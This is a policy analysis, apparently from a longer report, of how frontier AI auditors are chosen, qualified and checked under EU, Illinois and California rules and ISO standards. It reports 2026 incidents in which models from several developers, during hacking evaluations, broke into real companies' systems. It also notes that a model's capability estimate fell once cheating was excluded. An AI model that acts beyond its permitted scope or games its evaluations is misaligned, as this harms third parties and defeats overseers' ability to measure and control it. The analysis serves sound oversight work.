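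The Code requires developers to get independent outside reviews of their computer security only if their own expertise is inadequate, whereas it requires outside model evaluations even if their own staff are excellent. This may be because security reviewers learn how to break into the company, so each additional reviewer adds some risk. But a company is poorly placed to judge whether its own security experts are good enough.

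### Experts whom the Commission chooses

Under the Code, the developer chooses its evaluators, but Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The Office can do this if the information it has obtained from the developer is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf and can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

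These experts are closer to bank examiners than METR is, because the developer doesn't choose them or decide whether to let them in. They need expertise in AI and must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one they examine. This closes the gap on ties to rival developers, but if the Commission applies the condition strictly, it could exclude many of the most experienced people, who have often worked for a developer or relied on one for access. The Act leaves the selection procedure to implementing rules, which could matter as much as the condition.

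### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when SB 315 became law in July 2026. The bill passed the state's House of Representatives 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

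The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit but not an outside evaluation. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that its model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed this framework, published the required reports on its models, and met the other duties in the same part of the Act. The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess risk, and the developer must disclose how far they were involved in each major release, but the Act sets no minimum for their involvement.

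Suppose a framework commits the developer to a biology test before each release. An auditor would check whether staff ran the test and reported the result accurately. The developer could pass the audit even if the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous skill, unless the framework also required a good test. But this kind of auditor might catch a failure like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, if the framework required the filters to run everywhere.

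The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. A firm can therefore qualify through the experts it hires. Read literally, this wording would cover a firm that employed such an expert last year but has none now, though the firm might fail the general competence requirement. The audit report must list everyone who took part, so readers can at least look up their expertise.

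To keep the audit independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The ban on financial interests would stop Anthropic from hiring an auditor in which it owns shares. It is less clear whether the ban would exclude Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's models, because the Act does not define a financial interest. The Act has no cooling-off period for people who change jobs, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest that the people involved have and explain how the firm manages them.

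Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but a strict ban on notes would make it hard for an auditor to document the basis of its conclusions and even harder for anyone else to check the work.

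Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The regulators can ask for access to the report, though apparently also with redactions. Another part of the Act refers to unredacted reports in their possession, so the legislators may have expected them to see more. Unlike METR under its agreement with Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to dispute a redaction in public.

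Unlike the EU Code, the Act makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor, although its looser test of competence should make one easier to find. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so the first auditors may have little history to examine.

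Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If Brundage and colleagues' guess about audit prices is right, a first fine might cost a developer no more than a moderately thorough audit. For companies of this size, the risk of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

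### California's auditor registry

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It defines an "AI auditor" as a person or company that "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party". From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A non-profit's test of a new model for biological risk would usually not be a covered audit, because the non-profit is studying the model, not the company's compliance.

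To register, an auditor provides its contact details, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services, and the procedures and standards it uses. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Nobody has to pass an exam, so clients can learn from the registry who an auditor is but little about how good it is. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

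AB 1405 has the most specific independence rules of any of these laws. An auditor must refuse an audit if it has any "interest or relationship", financial or otherwise, that a reasonable person would expect to impair its judgement. Normal fees do not count. Auditors may not assess systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run, and nobody may seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. People who left the company less than 12 months ago may not audit matters for which they had material responsibility there.

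An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets them apply the day after they finish. This weakens the rule considerably, because the hope of a job can influence an auditor before any talks begin. But a longer ban might have discouraged people from becoming auditors, since developers are among the main employers in the field.

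The audit team must collectively have the skills the audit requires, including any specialised expertise. Its report must state what the auditors did not assess and describe any important gaps in their evidence or access. Both disclosures would be valuable in any frontier audit.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and reports. Those standards are mature and cover competence and objectivity, but they were not written for frontier AI. Complaints against accountants in good standing go to the state's accountancy board, which may have little experience judging audits of AI developers.

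### California's verification organisations

The second law creates a higher status for some auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that the state has designated for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". A state agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation. It must consider at least whether applicants can assess risks and explain their methods, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest, and are free from the assessed company's control.

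The Californian law's independence requirement is worded much like the EU Code's, but it does not mention financial dependence. Verifiers must have "no operational or management dependence" on the company. They can accept payment at market rates if it does not depend on the result, and the agency must consider whether they keep financial relationships from affecting their judgement. A verifier that earned nearly all its income from one developer would probably fail the European test but might pass the Californian one.

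SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Early versions gave developers a strong reason to take part, because certifying a model would have given them a defence against claims for harm it caused. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but is not conclusive.

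Developers now have less to gain from hiring a verifier, and some may not hire one. The change also removes the danger that a company could use a certificate from a lenient verifier to escape liability. How strict the system is will depend largely on the agency's criteria. The working groups that advise on those criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know what is technically possible, but they may work for companies that verifiers assess.

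Neither California's main frontier AI law nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to have independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The amended RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

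### How the rules treat the same auditor

An auditor can count as independent under one of these rules but not under another. The rules differ most on people who move between developers and auditors, and on firms that do other business with a developer.

| Tie | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns shares in the auditor | Excluded if this creates dependence or control | Excluded | Excluded if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
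| The auditor sells services built on the developer's models | Excluded if this makes the auditor dependent | Unclear, because the Act does not define a financial interest | Excluded if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| A team member is negotiating a job with the developer | No specific rule, but the auditor needs a conflict-of-interest policy | Allowed, but the report must disclose the conflict | Forbidden during the audit |
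| A team member left the developer six months ago | No specific rule, but the auditor needs a conflict-of-interest policy | Allowed, but the report must disclose any conflict | Forbidden if the person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
| A rival developer owns the auditor | No specific rule | No specific rule | Possibly excluded under the general rule |

California's AB 1405 would not have allowed the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it to do the same during a covered audit. In Illinois, that person could take part if the report disclosed the talks. But Illinois requires developers to have an audit, while California's stricter rule applies only if another law or a developer's own choice leads to one.

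| Rule | Must the developer use an outsider? | When? | Who chooses? | What qualifies the outsider? | What if the developer finds nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories must, unless the model is similarly safe | During the full risk assessment | The developer | Knowledge of the risk, evaluation experience, security and independence | It can proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty |
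| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the Commission decides to appoint experts | When information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The Commission | AI expertise and independence from all AI providers | The AI Office can do the evaluation itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for an audit of compliance | Every year from 2028 | The developer | Demonstrated competence and no financial interest on either side | The Act has no exception |
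| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors must register from 2029 | The client | Registration, independence and a team with the necessary skills | No duty to find one |
| California SB 813 | No | The state's criteria are due by 2028 | The state designates verifiers, and clients can choose among them | Expertise in AI risk, technical staff and independence | No duty to find one |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No audit duty | No rule | No rule | No duty to find one |

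Where these laws require a developer to use an outsider, the developer chooses which one. The laws would therefore not prevent the problem found in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported more favourably when the companies they audited chose and paid them. Only Article 92 takes the choice away from the developer, and the Commission does not have to use it.

### What the ISO standards certify

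Laws that refer to "best practices" or "generally accepted auditing standards" depend on those practices and standards existing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish several standards that could apply. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. A company can hire a certification body to check that it meets this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems, adding AI-specific rules on, for example, what auditors need to know and how long an audit should take. The older standard prohibits certifiers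 from consulting on the management systems of companies they certify.

A certificate of this kind is useful evidence that a company has procedures and follows them, but not that its models are safe or that the certifier could measure their capabilities. For example, an auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for biological testing, assigns trained staff to it and records the results, without being able to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen.

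The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, defines three types. Type A bodies are independent of everyone with an interest in what they inspect. Type B bodies belong to a larger organisation and inspect only for that organisation, while Type C bodies also belong to one but can work for others. An in-house team can therefore be accredited, meaning that an outside body formally recognises its competence, if it meets the rules for its type. A Type B team must be separate from the people who design and make the product. Many developers' evaluation teams also help to improve the models they test, so they would need to reorganise to qualify as Type B.

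Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, whether they are independent or part of a manufacturer. They must show that their staff are competent, their methods are valid for the purpose, and they understand the uncertainty in their results. They must also identify and manage threats to their impartiality. Accreditation covers only specified kinds of test, so accreditation to measure lead in water does not cover measuring bacteria.

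This approach would suit frontier evaluation better than a general certificate, because it could separate skill in cyber tests from skill in biology tests. An accreditor would first need a stable method and a way to tell whether a laboratory gets the right answer. Chemists can check this by sending several laboratories the same sample, containing a known amount of lead. But nobody knows the full abilities of a frontier model, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half once reviewers excluded the cheating. Models with planted faults could serve as known samples, but only for some tests.

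Meeting these standards does not show that an auditor can evaluate a frontier model, and neither does holding a personal certificate in AI auditing. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditing of management systems, and the standards for inspectors and laboratories are general frameworks that leave skills and methods to be worked out for each field. An auditor could therefore satisfy every formal requirement in Illinois or California and still lack the skill to find a dangerous capability.

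## How can an auditor be selected and checked?

Formal qualifications are not enough, so clients have to check for themselves whether an auditor can do the work. They can do this in seven steps, and the order matters because a client who starts by choosing a familiar firm may end up with whatever test that firm sells.

1. State the claim that the work should test, in words that a result could contradict.
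2. Decide whether the claim needs an outsider.
3. List the skills and access that the work requires.
4. Screen candidates for conflicts of interest, for security, and for how safely they run tests.
5. Agree on scope and publication before anyone has a result.
6. Run a short trial on a model whose abilities are already known.
7. Keep everything that another team would need to repeat the work.

### One release, three candidates

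Suppose a developer wants to release a model in eight weeks. The model scores just below the company's danger threshold for biology, and a score above it would mean months of extra work on safeguards. The staff believe the model is safe, but that claim is too vague to test. A better claim is that, even without safeguards and with good tools, the model gives a novice no more help with the hardest steps of making a pathogen than the company's previous model did.

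External evaluators need to check this claim because the score is close to the threshold and the developer gains from a low one. They must know which steps are hard and how to elicit a model's full abilities. They also need about 20 business days with a version of the model that doesn't refuse any requests.

The developer rates three candidate auditors from 1 to 5: its own team, a non-profit that specialises in biology, and a large consultancy that also sells services built on the developer's models.

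| Invented ratings | Internal team | Specialist non-profit | Large consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biology | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Elicitation | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Independence | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Security and safe testing | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Available staff | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 14 |

The internal team has the highest total, but in a total its strengths offset its lack of independence. The developer should set a minimum, say 3, for each of the first four qualities, which only the non-profit meets. The non-profit's shortage of staff is easier to fix, since the internal team can run the automated tests and help with elicitation while the non-profit writes the questions, marks the answers and judges the result. A consultancy might be better at checking that the developer's filters cover every route to the model, but this one's other business with the developer rules it out.

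Before signing a contract, the developer asks about the non-profit's donors, its staff's past and prospective jobs, and its earlier work. A public record makes this easier. For example, METR's public list of its work includes its reviews of developers' reports and an account of its own security incidents. The contract lets the non-profit publish its conclusion whatever it is, allows redactions only for listed kinds of secrets, and specifies in advance which result would contradict the claim.

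For the trial, the non-profit gets three days with an older model. The developer knows that this model solves 70 per cent of a set of tasks with good tools and 40 per cent with poor ones. If the non-profit reports a score near 40 per cent, its elicitation is too weak, and the developer learns this before a release depends on the non-profit's results.

Eight weeks contain 40 business days. If the contract and security checks take 10 days, the trial 3 and the main test 20, the developer has 7 days left to fix problems and retest. If it started two weeks later, it would have to shorten the test or delay the release. Afterwards, the developer stores the tested version, the settings and the logs, and the non-profit holds back some of its questions, so that a second team can repeat the test with questions the model cannot have seen.

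### What kinds of firm are available

For audits of company practice, clients have more firms to choose from. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) use five criteria to rate six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy.

| | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
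|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on everything, but accounting firms and AI evaluation firms have the most complementary strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest a Big Four accounting firm alone as the minimum, a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm as a more ambitious choice, and a Big Four firm with subject experts as the most thorough. Joint reviews require more contracts, however, and if the review misses something, each firm can blame the other. A client could reduce this risk by making one firm responsible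 for the whole report.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and one of the researchers works at METR, an evaluation firm. The ratings also date from May 2025, and METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so evaluation firms probably deserve more than a "low" for reviewing experience today.

Homewood and colleagues do not rate how safely a firm can run a dangerous test. Compliance reviewers seldom need this skill because they mostly read documents and interview staff, but evaluators who test models' hacking ability do, as several developers discovered in 2026.

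### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular is a security company that tests models for several leading developers. During its tests of hacking skill, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the most detail about how this happened. In both of their cases, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

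Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found six in which Claude models gained access to three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

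OpenAI (2026) published its account five days later. Meta's statement is in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Google's is in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular, the contractor, gave its explanation in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

| Party | Its account of the cause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular about internet access, and checks that both companies failed to make |
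| OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment, and a fictional target whose name matched a real website |
| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | A bug in the test environment (Google adds that its model stopped in all three cases) |
| Irregular | Internet access that it provided unintentionally, and "human oversight" in choosing the fictional name |

All five accounts describe an open connection rather than a model breaking through a working barrier. They disagree about how widespread the problem was. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. The Record points out that Irregular's post examines only one of the three. Irregular has a commercial reason to minimize the fault, and the developers have a reason to blame their contractor. Anthropic's account is the most useful to other clients because it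 includes the company's own failures. Nobody had checked every connection before the tests began, watched the runs as they happened, or read the logs thoroughly enough.

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May, but nobody noticed until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic told Irregular, which then told the other developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the public learned in stages over seven weeks, and describes the episode as largely one problem at one supplier. When several developers share a contractor, a single mistake can affect them all.

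Keeping every test offline would not be a complete solution. Irregular argues that an offline test can underestimate a model because real attackers use the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July. OpenAI reports that the institute told the models which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet, and then found 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, which reduced the delay in discovering the mistake from months to days, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

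Clients should therefore ask who checks the connections before each run, who watches during it, what would make the evaluator stop, and how soon the evaluator would tell the client. Clients should also allow time for these precautions. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete such evaluations, each of which can involve thousands of simulations.

### Two attacks on METR

Evaluators also have to protect what developers entrust to them. METR (2026) reported in February that it had six levels of confidentiality, code names for unreleased models, background checks for new staff and security tests at least once a year. It also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time, but not how well they work over the following months.

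In March, an attacker stole a METR access key for publicly available models. METR (2026) explains that a researcher had put the key on a personal machine running an app that did not require a login. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was used to high usage and had received the credits free, so neither the volume nor a bill alerted it.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some unpublished data open to anyone who found a particular bug. The data included sensitive material from models, which should not have been there. An independent security researcher reported the bug. METR and its security consultants concluded that the attackers had obtained no sensitive information in either incident. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems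 from its internal ones, and tightened its rules on using personal machines.

A client learns more from METR's account than from the certificate, although the account relies on METR's own investigation and METR made minor changes to the wording after showing the text to AI companies. An evaluator that reports no incidents may be more secure, or may not have looked for any. Clients should ask every candidate what has gone wrong and what it changed afterwards. Clients should also share only what the work requires. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

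### Who should choose

A developer can choose an auditor quickly and knows which secrets the auditor will see. But it can also choose a lenient one, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose them.

The developer's board is a somewhat better choice to select the auditor. In listed US companies, a committee of independent directors appoints the financial auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts do not choose who checks them. An AI developer could copy this immediately, without a new law. But the directors would still want the company to succeed, and few of them could tell a good biology test from a poor one.

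A regulator could choose the auditor. It has no stake in the release, but it needs staff who know the evaluators and can decide within days. A lottery among accredited firms needs less judgement at the time of choosing, because the difficult decision about which firms to accredit has already been made.

Choosing the auditor by lottery is a weaker safeguard if the developer can reject firms without giving a reason. Suppose five firms are accredited and the developer knows that one is lenient. If it can choose freely, it can be certain of getting that firm. A random draw cuts its chance to 20 per cent, but if it can first reject two firms, it will reject two strict ones and raise its chance to 33 per cent. The developer should be able to object to a firm only for a stated reason, such as a link to a rival, and someone else should rule on the objection.

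For routine tests, letting the developer choose its auditor does little harm. When a release depends on a result near a danger threshold, a regulator should choose the auditor, by lot if several firms are qualified. Until a regulator has that power, independent directors are the best substitute.

### Testing an auditor

The client can check an auditor's work by planting flaws, by commissioning the same audit twice, or by repeating a sample of the results.

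A client can estimate how much an auditor misses by planting flaws, as in the study where teams searched a model for a hidden goal. Suppose a client plants ten flaws in a set of records and the auditor finds eight of them, along with four real problems. If real problems are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditor probably missed about one real problem out of five. Planted flaws may be easier to find, so the auditor may have missed more. The client should also include some records without planted flaws, to catch auditors who flag everything.

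Duplicate audits, in which two teams work separately and then compare their lists, can check auditors even when nobody knows how many problems exist. Suppose one team finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If both teams tend to notice the same obvious problems, the true total is higher than 20.

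The cheapest way to check an auditor is usually to repeat a sample of its work. If a tenth of the auditor's results are false and re-checking a false result always exposes it, ten re-checks have a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^10), and 22 re-checks have a 90 per cent chance.

| Share of results that a re-check would expose as false | Chance of catching at least one in 10 re-checks | In 22 re-checks | Re-checks needed for a 90 per cent chance |
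|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 65 per cent | 90 per cent | 22 |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 68 per cent | 45 |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 230 |

The 5 per cent row also applies if 10 per cent of an auditor's results are false but re-checkers recognise only half of the false ones. If the auditor's method is flawed, re-checkers who use the same method may recognise none.

Random sampling works poorly for rare failures. Anthropic found 6 bad runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one of them, and an auditor would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Automated searches can cover every run, but Irregular says existing tools work poorly because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. Testing the setup directly works better for this kind of failure. Checking whether the machines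 could reach the internet might have revealed the fault before the first run.

### Inspecting the auditors

Clients can't easily compare auditors, and readers of a published report can't check the auditor at all. In US finance, a public body called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks auditors for them. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms must register with the board before they can audit companies with listed shares. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

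The board's inspectors select some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the auditors' working papers and question them. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps criticism of a firm's general quality control confidential for a year and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. It can also fine firms or bar them from the work.

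The board's staff reported that inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and about 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from about 26 to about 20 per cent. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were wrong. The rates also overstate how common deficiencies are if inspectors succeed in picking the riskier audits. But inspectors still find many poorly supported opinions, even though financial auditors have exams, settled standards and decades of practice. AI auditors have had no comparable inspection, so nobody knows how often their opinions are poorly supported.

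Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Accreditation would have several levels and separate endorsements for specialities, so clients would learn much more from it than from California's registry. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. These assessments could begin without legislation.

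The main objection, as with licensing, is that the science is too young to standardise. The Frontier Model Forum says that dangerous-capability evaluations lack technical standards and that assessors' study designs differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

This is a good reason not to standardise how evaluators measure a model's biological skill, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest of their work unstandardised. Checking network connections, protecting access keys, keeping logs, declaring conflicts and reporting incidents are old problems with well-tested solutions. After the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter that called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, and described such misconfigurations as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Accreditation could begin with those operational requirements and add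 measurement methods as evaluators agree on them. Inspectors could meanwhile judge whether an auditor's evidence supports its conclusion, which is much of what the PCAOB's inspectors do, without prescribing how to collect it.

Frontier AI has far fewer audits than finance, which limits what an inspector can learn from them. If an auditor completes five audits a year and a tenth of its conclusions are false, an inspector who re-examined all five would have only a 41 per cent chance of catching a false one. A 90 per cent chance would require 22 audits, which would take more than four years to accumulate. Inspectors would learn faster by re-checking many individual results within each audit, such as marked answers, interview notes and log searches. Auditors would have to keep those records, and developers would have to let the inspectors see them.
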